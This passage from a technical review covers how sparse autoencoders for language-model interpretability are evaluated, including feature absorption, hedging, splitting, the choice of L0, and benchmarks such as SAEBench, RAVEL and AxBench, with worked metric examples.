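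A toy experiment in the same paper shows that training finds the absorbed solution, which the proof doesn't establish. The experiment used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When they occurred independently, an L1 SAE recovered all four. When one became the child of another, with the same 20% overlap as above, the SAE learned the absorbed pair and still recovered the two unrelated features. Absorption was only partial when the parent's size varied. With parent and child both at 1.0, the SAE's parent feature activated at 0.22, and its activation fell to zero when the parent dropped to 0.75. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, its presence still lowered the activation of the SAE's parent feature from 1.00 to 0.67.

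### Measuring absorption in a language model

Spelling makes a good test because a word's first letter is unambiguous. The absorption team gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations, and compared it with the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs performed as well as the probes. At low L0, the features were rarely active on words that didn't start with the letter, but they missed many that did. At high L0, the reverse was true.

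In one layer 3 SAE, the "starts with S" feature had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms or misses. It was silent on "short", and a feature for that particular word was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, a fifth of the main feature's, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other feature did. Ablating it made little difference once the team had removed the probe direction from it, which shows that the "short" feature was carrying the spelling information.

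The absorption rate counts such cases automatically:

1. Find the main features for a letter. Train a probe on only the k most useful SAE features, and raise k for as long as each addition lifts F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent.
3. For each word, estimate how much ablating each feature would lower the correct letter's output score relative to the average wrong letter's.
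4. Count an absorption if the most damaging feature has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.
5. Divide the count by the number of words the full probe classified correctly.

The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets of L1 and TopK SAEs on other models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0. These rates are probably underestimates, because the metric counts only cases where one absorbing feature dominates and the main features don't activate at all, so it misses partial absorption. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt and ablating anything at the word itself has little effect. The team chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and tested only spelling concepts.

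An evaluator with labelled examples of another concept can still look for absorption by studying the inputs where a feature should be active but isn't. Looking only at the feature's top activations will never reveal it.

Of the remedies in the previous section, Matryoshka training reduces absorption most, but it somewhat worsens reconstruction and lengthens training. OrtSAE reduces absorption less but has almost no effect on either. *C²R* (2026) attributes absorption and splitting to objectives that score each input separately, and adds a penalty for representing similar inputs inconsistently. It reports less of both problems with no loss of reconstruction.

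### Hedging

Matryoshka also has a less obvious drawback, hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced to the reconstruction error. Suppose the SAE in the same parent-and-child example has only one feature and no offsets. If the feature's direction is exactly f₁, it reconstructs 80% of the parent inputs perfectly and misses the child on the rest, for an average squared error of 0.20. Tilting the direction towards f₂, to (0.97, 0.23), reduces the average to about 0.15. The tilt adds a small error to the inputs that were perfect, but it reduces the large error on the rest, and squaring gives large errors more weight.

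Chanin and colleagues' single-feature SAE learned almost this mixture, with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help because the child never occurs without the parent, so the mixed feature is active no more often than a clean one. When the two concepts were positively correlated but could each occur alone, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When they were negatively correlated, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of the second concept, and a stronger L1 penalty again didn't help.

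| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity pressure | Reconstruction error |
| Concepts involved | Parent and child, each with its own feature | Any correlated concepts, at least one without a feature |
| Wider dictionary | Worse | Better |
| Parent's encoder | Gains a negative child component | Gains a positive child component |
| Parent's decoder | Unchanged | Gains the same component as the encoder |

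Because of the effects of width, an evaluator can't avoid absorption by choosing a small dictionary. The last row suggests a way to detect hedging. If a feature's decoder direction includes part of a concept that has no feature of its own, that part should disappear from the direction when the concept gets its own feature.

Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training both it and an unextended copy, and measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions to allow for noise, and called the result the "hedging degree". On Gemma 2 2B, it was high in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer. It fell with width but was still above zero at 65,536. It was higher in BatchTopK SAEs than in L1 SAEs, perhaps because L1 discourages some of the mixing. In one example, a new feature for stylesheets in web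 pages took its largest component from a feature for the HTML attribute that links to them. The test takes a lot of compute because it requires more training.

In a Matryoshka SAE, the small inner dictionaries hedge while the full dictionary absorbs, and the two errors push the parent's encoder in opposite directions. Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss to balance these errors, although no single weight can cancel both for every feature. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave an almost perfect result. On Gemma 2 2B, making each dictionary's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one beat both an ordinary Matryoshka SAE and a flat one on three of the benchmarks, including probing, and absorption stayed low. Scores on another benchmark, meant to measure much the same thing as one of those three,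 were better with higher inner weights, and the team couldn't explain why.

Siblings can merge too. In Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, each child is a shared parent direction plus a perpendicular part of size α that distinguishes it. If k children occur together, separate child features reconstruct the input exactly at a sparsity cost of λk. A single parent feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The single feature is cheaper when

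λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.5 for two children to 0.33 for four, so features merge under less sparsity pressure when more siblings occur together. TopK SAEs trained on synthetic data switched within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the children lose their features and the parent has no gaps. They found structure in Pythia-160m's SAEs that matched the prediction, and they rejected hedging as the explanation because the encoder and decoder directions agreed closely. But this agreement doesn't rule out hedging, which changes the encoder and decoder in the same way and so would also produce close agreement.

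### Splitting and composed features

In a wider dictionary, several specific features often replace a general one, which is called splitting. One Gemma Scope SAE had separate features for words starting with "l" and with "L". Step 1 of the absorption metric detects this because adding the second feature raises the probe's F1 well above what the first achieves alone. In Gemma Scope, splitting was more common at low L0. Splitting isn't always a fault, since both features in the example are easy to recognise and some questions need the finer distinction.

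Splitting and absorption are closely related. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that every optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data. One of them rules out a feature that is active only when another is active, unless their directions coincide. An optimal dictionary therefore can't keep both "Labrador" and "dog" in their natural form. It can remove the overlap and satisfy the condition by splitting "dog" into breeds, or by narrowing it to "dog of no other listed breed", which is absorption.

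Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of features in an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations. The lack of nested features in such a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model lacks nested concepts. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia or computer code, so the check can also be used to detect when a dictionary doesn't suit new data.

Because the L1 penalty favours one feature pointing straight at an input over two that share it, an optimal dictionary of unlimited width can give every data point its own feature, as Dorrell shows. The penalty also limits this splitting, because another feature can't reduce the loss once no input has a reconstruction error longer than λ. An experiment in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) is consistent with this limit. It used small networks trained on a task with a limited number of meaningful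 features, and dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With an L1 strength of 0.1 or more, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, it kept growing, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Retraining at two or three widths is therefore a simple way to check whether a feature count is meaningful or just depends on the dictionary's size.

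Extra width also favours composed features, which stand for combinations of independent concepts. Suppose every input has one of two colours and one of two shapes, with all four directions perpendicular. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape needs two active features per input, while one with a feature for each combination also has four features but needs only one active. With ten colours and ten shapes, the combinations would take 100 features instead of 20, so only a wide dictionary would have room for them.

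It is harder to tell when this merging is a mistake. If no colour ever occurs without a shape, the activations alone are consistent with either a single "red square" feature or separate features for colour and shape. "Red square" is the wrong unit only if the model uses redness separately, and establishing that requires an intervention. An evaluator can find candidate merged features by checking which decoder directions a small second SAE like Levinson's reconstructs easily. The penalties on decoder directions described in the previous section reduce merging, but have the drawbacks discussed there.

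### Choosing the wrong L0

A dictionary of the right width will still mix concepts if too few features can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five perpendicular features, of which an average of two were present on each input. One was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, even an SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it, adding some of the correlated feature to each of the other four. When the correlations were negative, it subtracted some of that feature instead. In a language model, a feature for French poetry could similarly include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

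A larger toy model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed features but still got many right. With an L0 of 5, every feature it learned was mixed with others, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary at the same L0. An evaluator using the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity would therefore reject a perfect dictionary whenever the SAE's L0 is below the true L0.

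The paper proposes a test that doesn't need the true features. Most concepts are absent from a typical input, so a clean decoder direction should have a dot product near zero with it. A contaminated direction has a larger dot product with many inputs. The test subtracts the decoder's offset from each of b inputs, computes the dot product of every decoder direction with every input, and sorts the results from largest to smallest. It then takes the value at position n × b, where n is well above any plausible L0 (about half the dictionary's width works well). A lower value suggests cleaner features.

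In the 50-feature model, this score was lowest at an L0 of exactly 11. For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Probes using a few SAE features also worked best at around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. On Gemma, the score was nearly flat above 200 and its minimum fell in that range, so an evaluator should look for the L0 where the sharp rise begins rather than the minimum. Finding that point requires training SAEs at many values of L0.

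There may be no single correct L0. Some of Gemma's features seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. In the spelling experiments, the cleanest first-letter features came from SAEs with an L0 of 25–100. JumpReLU works better at a high L0, probably because each feature has its own threshold. In the toy model, its L0 stayed close to the true value across a wide range of penalty strengths.

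### When recovery is possible

The most encouraging theory comes from compressed sensing, which studies how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. The spark of a set of directions is the smallest number of them that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, only one combination of k or fewer directions can produce a given activation. If two different combinations produced the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a linear dependence among at most 2k directions, which contradicts the spark being greater than 2k. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that classifiers can learn representations with this property, so sparse underlying variables can still be recovered from them.

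The three-direction dictionary in the first section has a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only inputs with one active feature. In higher dimensions it can cover inputs with many more active features, but it assumes that the directions are known and that an algorithm searches for the sparsest combination. An SAE has to learn the directions, and its encoder does little more than one matrix multiplication. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that such an encoder is too simple to solve the sparse coding problem, and adds that researchers know little about whether SAEs learn dictionaries that would make the solution unique.

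*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimise the SAE's loss if the dictionary is wide enough, no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and features are so rare that an input almost never contains more than one. The last condition is very far from the case of an SAE with an L0 of 200, which has an average of 200 features active on each input.

Even extreme sparsity doesn't guarantee a unique solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) shows that some dictionaries reach zero reconstruction error without containing a single true feature. Training can also get stuck at a bad solution. In the paper's example, the data has two perpendicular true features, and an SAE with k = 1 has two features of its own. One SAE feature is active for both true features and always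 outputs their average, while the other is dead. The loss is well above its minimum, but its slope is zero, so gradient descent stays there. Restarting dead features lets training escape, and it lowered the loss on Llama 3.1 8B.

Tang and colleagues also propose anchoring, which ties some of the SAE's features to directions already known to be meaningful. Someone has to supply those directions. On synthetic data with 1,000 features, anchoring raised recovery from 84–85% to 87–89% for TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered nothing in this test, but they had more than 1,500 features active on inputs that contained about ten, so their sparsity penalties were probably far too weak for a fair comparison.

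These results describe what minimises a loss, but a trained SAE may not reach that minimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 L1 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, some of them nested as parent and child. Theory predicts that nested features will merge, but none of the SAEs merged any. None recovered the full dictionary either, even when no features were nested. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the best-matching learned feature for a typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5–0.7. Neither doubling the training nor using a more standard optimiser made a difference.

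Reconstruction was probably good because 75 or more features were active on an average input. With more active features than dimensions, they could fit almost anything. An evaluator can detect this failure by comparing L0 with the dimension of the activations. Plascencia's strongest penalty would shrink an isolated activation of 1 by only 0.01. Stronger penalties might do better, although the match with the true features was already getting worse at the strongest penalties tested.

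Researchers also disagree about what causes absorption. The arguments in *A is for Absorption* and by Dorrell imply that it would persist even under perfect optimisation. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* attributes merging and splitting to the objective, but absorption to the order in which the SAE learns its features, since each learned feature changes what is left for the next to explain. If that is right, a different training schedule might reduce absorption without changing the loss.

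The same paper proves that a sparse autoencoder can recover a feature's direction without recovering its activation pattern, and vice versa. For example, a benchmark that compared only decoder directions would give the absorbed "starts with S" feature a perfect score, even though it doesn't activate on a fifth of the inputs where it should.

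## Scoring reconstruction, concepts and control

An evaluator can tell from the training objective which faults to expect in an SAE, but not how severe they are. The easiest measurements need only the SAE and its language model. Tests of concepts also need labelled text, and tests of control need interventions on the model.

### Reconstruction at matched sparsity

The usual starting point is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

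FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and both sums run over all evaluation tokens. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and replacing every activation with the average gives 1. An SAE that explains 70% of the variance has an FVU of 0.30.

*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) uses the measure on a transformer that models the course of patients' diseases. Its SAE had an FVU of 0.002, compared with 0.786 for a sparse code built from the directions of greatest variance. According to the paper, a high FVU limits how faithfully a code represents the activations, but doesn't show that its individual features are uninformative. A low FVU can also mislead, because if one direction holds most of the variance, an SAE can score well by reconstructing that direction and little else.

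FVU also counts every error equally, although the model may ignore some errors and be badly disrupted by others. Evaluators therefore run the model with the reconstruction in place of the activation and measure how much its next-token loss rises. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turn this into a score called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H_orig)

H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 12.5, the score is (12.5 − 2.7)/(12.5 − 2.5), or 0.98. An SAE that raises the loss twice as much, to 2.9, still scores 0.96. Zeroing the whole activation raises the loss so much that almost any SAE scores well by comparison, so the raw rise in loss is worth reporting too.

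Neither number means much without L0. Principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses activations along their directions of greatest variance, reconstructs them perfectly if it keeps every direction, but then nearly every "feature" is active on every token. To compare types of SAE fairly, researchers train each type at several sparsity levels, plot error against L0, and compare the curves at the same L0. Karvonen and colleagues targeted L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They recommend testing several values between 20 and 200, because many of the other scores also depend on L0, and a difference in sparsity can look like a better method when SAEs are compared at only one point.

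L0 doesn't show how activity is spread across the dictionary. With 1,000 features, an L0 of 10 could mean that every feature is active on 1% of tokens, or that five features are always active and the rest are each active on about 0.5%. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both contain features that are active on many tokens and often seem uninterpretable. They removed most of the features active on more than about 10% of tokens by adding the features' squared frequencies to the JumpReLU penalty, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. A histogram of feature frequencies shows both these high-frequency features and dead ones. Dead features matter when comparing SAEs because two SAEs with 65,000 features each aren't effectively the same size if half of one's features are dead.

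### Automated interpretation

SAEBench tests descriptions much as Cunningham and colleagues did. GPT-4o-mini describes a feature, then uses the description to predict which of 14 unlabelled passages activate the feature. Two of the passages are those that activate it most strongly, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 features that aren't dead.

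Most features don't activate on most random passages, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 10 times in 14 and score 0.71. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 0.7 to 1, so small differences matter more than they seem. Gemma Scope features scored well above neurons, PCA directions and single entries of the activation vector.

Smith and colleagues object to weighting all features equally when averaging interpretability scores. They imagine an SAE for activations with N entries, in which N features do all the reconstruction and a far larger number each respond to one pair of words. The unweighted average would be almost perfect even if the N features that reconstruct the activations were uninterpretable. Weighting each feature by how often it is active exposes the problem, and they recommend reporting both averages. High scores also don't show that a feature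 reflects anything the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on models with random weights often score about as well as SAEs trained on real ones.

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) evaluates sparse autoencoders without a language-model judge, because a judge adds cost and randomness. GPT-4.1 wrote the benchmark's 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, which cover 1,000 subjects. For each pair, the benchmark averages every feature's activation over each story, giving two vectors, V₁ and V₂. After rescaling, the largest entry of |V₁ − V₂| is the contrastive score. The independence score is the largest difference between V₁ + V₂ and its average over all pairs. The final score is the sum of these two scores minus 0.25 times a sparsity term.

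CE-Bench ranked pairs of SAEs in the same order as SAEBench's interpretability score 77% of the time, and 70% of the time without the sparsity term. Gulko and colleagues chose the sparsity term's weight of 0.25 to maximise this agreement, so the 77% is probably optimistic. Each of the two main scores also depends on a single best feature, and a wider dictionary has more chances to contain a high-scoring one, which could explain why CE-Bench scores rose with width. The method looks useful for screening many SAEs with little compute, but it reveals little about a typical feature.

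### A probing score by hand

Sparse probing tests whether a few features can detect a concept that the evaluator already has labels for. Suppose the concept is "this text is in French", and the evaluator has four French texts and four others. The table gives three features' average activations on each text.

| Feature | French texts | Other texts | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2.75 |
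| B | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 2, 2 | 0.25 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

With k = 1, the probe uses only the feature with the largest difference in means, which is A. A threshold of 2 correctly classifies three of the four French texts and all four others, for an accuracy of 7/8, or 0.875. With k = 2, the probe adds C. The sum A + C is at least 3 on every French text and at most 1 on the rest, so accuracy rises to 1. C is active exactly on the French text that A misses, which is the pattern that absorption and splitting produce. A large improvement from k = 1 to k = 2 is therefore a reason to look at the examples the first feature missed.

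Many studies report AUC (or AUROC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. The three French texts on which feature A is active each score higher than all four non-French texts, which contributes 12 points. The French text on which it is silent ties with three non-French texts and scores lower than one, which adds 1.5. Dividing the total by the 16 possible pairs gives an AUC of 13.5/16, or 0.84.

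The evaluator selects the features and fits the probe on one set of texts, then scores the probe on another. SAEBench uses 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, product reviews, news topics, and human and programming languages, with 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts for each. All the SAEs beat the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from single entries of the activation vector, but they scored close to one another. Random seeds account for some of the differences. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) retrained one SAE with five seeds and found an average single-feature accuracy of 0.765 over 113 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.004. A gap of 0.01 between two individual SAEs could therefore be due to the random seed.

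A probe's score also needs controls, because many features may carry a little information about any topic. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares probes on selected features with three controls: probes on 20 randomly chosen active features, on the full activation, and on the activation's direction of greatest variance.

### Testing whether concepts come apart

A probe can show that a feature carries a concept without showing that it carries nothing else. RAVEL tests this by trying to change one fact about a thing while leaving its other facts alone. For example, the evaluator tries to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French:

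1. Encode the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE.
2. Learn which features to copy from Tokyo to Paris, using examples of facts that should change and facts that shouldn't.
3. Decode the edited features, put the result into the model, and let it complete sentences about Paris.
4. Average two scores: how often the intended fact changes (cause) and how often the others stay the same (isolation).

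SAEBench does this for cities and Nobel Prize winners. A supervised method that can learn its own directions scored 0.87, a practical ceiling. The SAE from the seed experiment above scored 0.698 on cause and 0.736 on isolation, for an average of 0.717. Karvonen and colleagues don't add the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, because doing so lowered scores, often by about 0.02. RAVEL scores may therefore partly reflect reconstruction quality.

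Changing one or two features can sometimes change the fact a model states, even if the concept is spread over dozens of features. Removing the concept completely requires finding all the features that carry it, so Karvonen and colleagues added two tests that set features to zero.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data contains only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The evaluator finds the features that most affect a separate gender probe, usually 20 of them, sets them to zero, and tests the classifier on professors and nurses of both genders:

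SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased)

A_clean is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate, the clean one 95%, and the ablated one 81%, the SCR score is 21/35, or 0.6, which means that ablation recovered 60% of the accuracy lost to the bias.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes and doesn't need correlated labels. The evaluator trains a probe for each class, such as dentist, architect and filmmaker, then ablates the features most relevant to one class and measures how much accuracy every probe loses:

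TPP = (average loss for the targeted class) − (average loss for the other classes)

If ablating the dentist features lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2, that class contributes 0.28 to the score. A low score can mean that the features captured little of the concept or that they also captured others, so the two averages are more informative than their difference.

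In the unlearning test, the evaluator tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. This involves discarding features that are often active on ordinary Wikipedia text, selecting the 10 or 20 remaining features most often active on a biology corpus, and setting them to a large negative value whenever they activate. The evaluator tries 16 combinations of settings and keeps those that preserve at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions. The score is the lowest accuracy among these on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Gemma 2 2B had enough knowledge for only one of the available unlearning tests, so this score covers a narrow subject.

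The remaining test in the suite measures the absorption rate, which Karvonen and colleagues extended to count partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed direction.

### What SAEBench found

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls SAEBench "the standard benchmark for SAE evaluation". SAEBench's main comparison covers more than 200 SAEs of seven types: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka and p-annealing, an L1 variant whose penalty gradually approaches a count of active features. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. All the SAEs used the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in score.

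On Gemma, with 65,000 features and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka ranked fifth on this measure, but at L0 values from 40 to 200 it came first on five of the eight tests: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP.

This reversal is consistent with the Matryoshka loss, which keeps general features from splitting into specific ones. That helps on SCR and TPP because those tests ablate only a small group of features, and ablating 20 features does not remove a concept spread over a hundred. However, above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the others. On Pythia-160M its lead on SCR disappeared, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographics less clearly.

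Other rankings also changed with the metric. P-annealing SAEs beat Gated SAEs on absorption, although Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss, but the widest ones with an L0 above 200 were the best at single-feature probing.

Width and L0 also pull the scores in different directions:

| Score | Wider dictionary | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | High |
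| Automated interpretability | Better | Low |
| Single-feature probing | Little change | Often moderate |
| SCR | Worse for most types, better for Matryoshka | Moderate |
| TPP | Worse for most types | Above 400 |
| Absorption | More of it, though only slightly more for Matryoshka | High |

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the declines with width. Most autoencoder types still got worse with width when the number of ablated features ranged from 5 to 500, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that 20 features are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. An exception was ReLU, whose SCR scores improved between 16,000 and 65,000 features, though from a very low start.

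They suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. By the test in *Sparse but Wrong*, however, features in Gemma 2 2B start to mix when L0 falls below about 200. They also decline to combine the scores into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary. That seems right, since someone who wants readable features and someone who wants to remove a concept would choose different SAEs from the same table. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines how far to trust small gaps in any of these scores.

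### Supervised probes as a baseline

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features offer any advantage over an ordinary probe on the full activation, which someone with labelled examples could train instead. The study used 113 yes-or-no datasets, from grammatical errors to front-page headlines, and worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, trained on the full activations.

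Testing many SAE probes and reporting the best one would favour SAEs by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by picking whichever method did best on validation data for each task, as a practitioner would. They then compared test AUC with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test AUC.

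The team then tested harder conditions, where they expected a small set of meaningful features to help most. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these tests. On eight datasets where the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, logistic regression generally did better than SAE probes.

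In one of those failures, a feature that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It didn't activate on the French phrase at all. Its label was too broad, which English examples alone would never have revealed.

Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes using each feature's maximum over the whole text slightly beat ordinary probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline probes still used only the last token. When the team also gave them a way to combine information across tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

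Smith and colleagues ran a more practical test, detecting harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on requests disguised with one set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on different requests and jailbreaks. A linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new data. Single SAE features couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and worked on similar data, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

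Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. A linear probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. It is less clear how far the result applies to SAEs in general. If "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, even a perfect SAE would have no advantage over a linear probe. Smith and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they are unsure whether it should do better on this task.

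Synthetic data removes that uncertainty, because every target is a single underlying feature that a perfect SAE would detect. On their benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an average F1 of 0.974 for logistic regression and about 0.88 for the best SAE, so SAEs fall short even on the kind of concept they should find.

Linear probes also have weaknesses. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that, under superposition, they can fail badly when the test data combines familiar concepts in new ways. The training data may, for example, contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. A linear probe can fit the training combinations well and still fail on the new one, because compressing the concepts into fewer dimensions makes the boundary it needs to learn nonlinear. The paper recommends better methods for finding the sparse combination of concepts behind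 each activation, rather than returning to probes.

### Steering with AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting a concept and of making a model write about it. The benchmark used 500 concepts per layer, taken from published descriptions of Gemma Scope features, for two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, plus test examples that included deliberately misleading cases, such as a related word used in a different sense.

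For steering, a language-model judge gives each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. For example, a response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the user's question scores zero overall.

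| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

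Choosing the SAE feature with labelled data nearly eliminated the gap in detection, so most of that gap came from poor descriptions rather than missing features. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the detection task may not require much understanding of the concepts. Better selection did not improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but steered even worse than the SAE features, so the gap between detecting a concept and controlling it isn't peculiar to SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that evaluators should instead choose steering features by their effect on the output.

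Every concept came from a description of an SAE feature, so each had a feature that supposedly matched it, which should help SAEs in the comparison. But the descriptions often concern particular words rather than broader ideas, and Wu and colleagues accept that this partly explains the SAEs' poor scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied by changing how features get their labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their questions with topics. For each feature, they measured how well its frequency in a post predicted each tag, then kept the 50 best matches that also passed a check on the feature's effect on the output. On several of the sites, the resulting features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but they still did worse than prompting. Neither dropping the check on output effects nor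 changing the SAE's L0 made much difference.

This shows that some SAE features are much better for steering than AxBench's average suggested, but not that SAEs match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen compared their selected features with the LoRA score from AxBench, which came from different concepts. The new labels also seem easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Keeping only the 50 best matches also tests something different from AxBench, because a user who needs to steer a particular concept can't swap it for one that the SAE represents well.

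In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) moved to concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They represent each concept as a region of activation space, steer the model towards random points in that region, and add a fourth score for variety, so that a method that only produces dogs for "animals" scores badly. On Gemma 3 1B, SAE features scored 0.99 out of 2, prompting 0.98, and the best supervised method 1.59. On larger models, prompting beat every other method overall.

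The SAE's low score may be due more to how the test used its features than to the features themselves. The best methods sampled points around the concept's average activation, while the SAE's points were centred on zero. On Gemma 3 1B, sampling in random directions around that average scored 1.39, well above the SAE. Centring the SAE's points on the same average would make the comparison fairer.

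### Known and unknown concepts

All these baselines need someone to name the concept in advance. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results come from tasks where the concept is already known, and that SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

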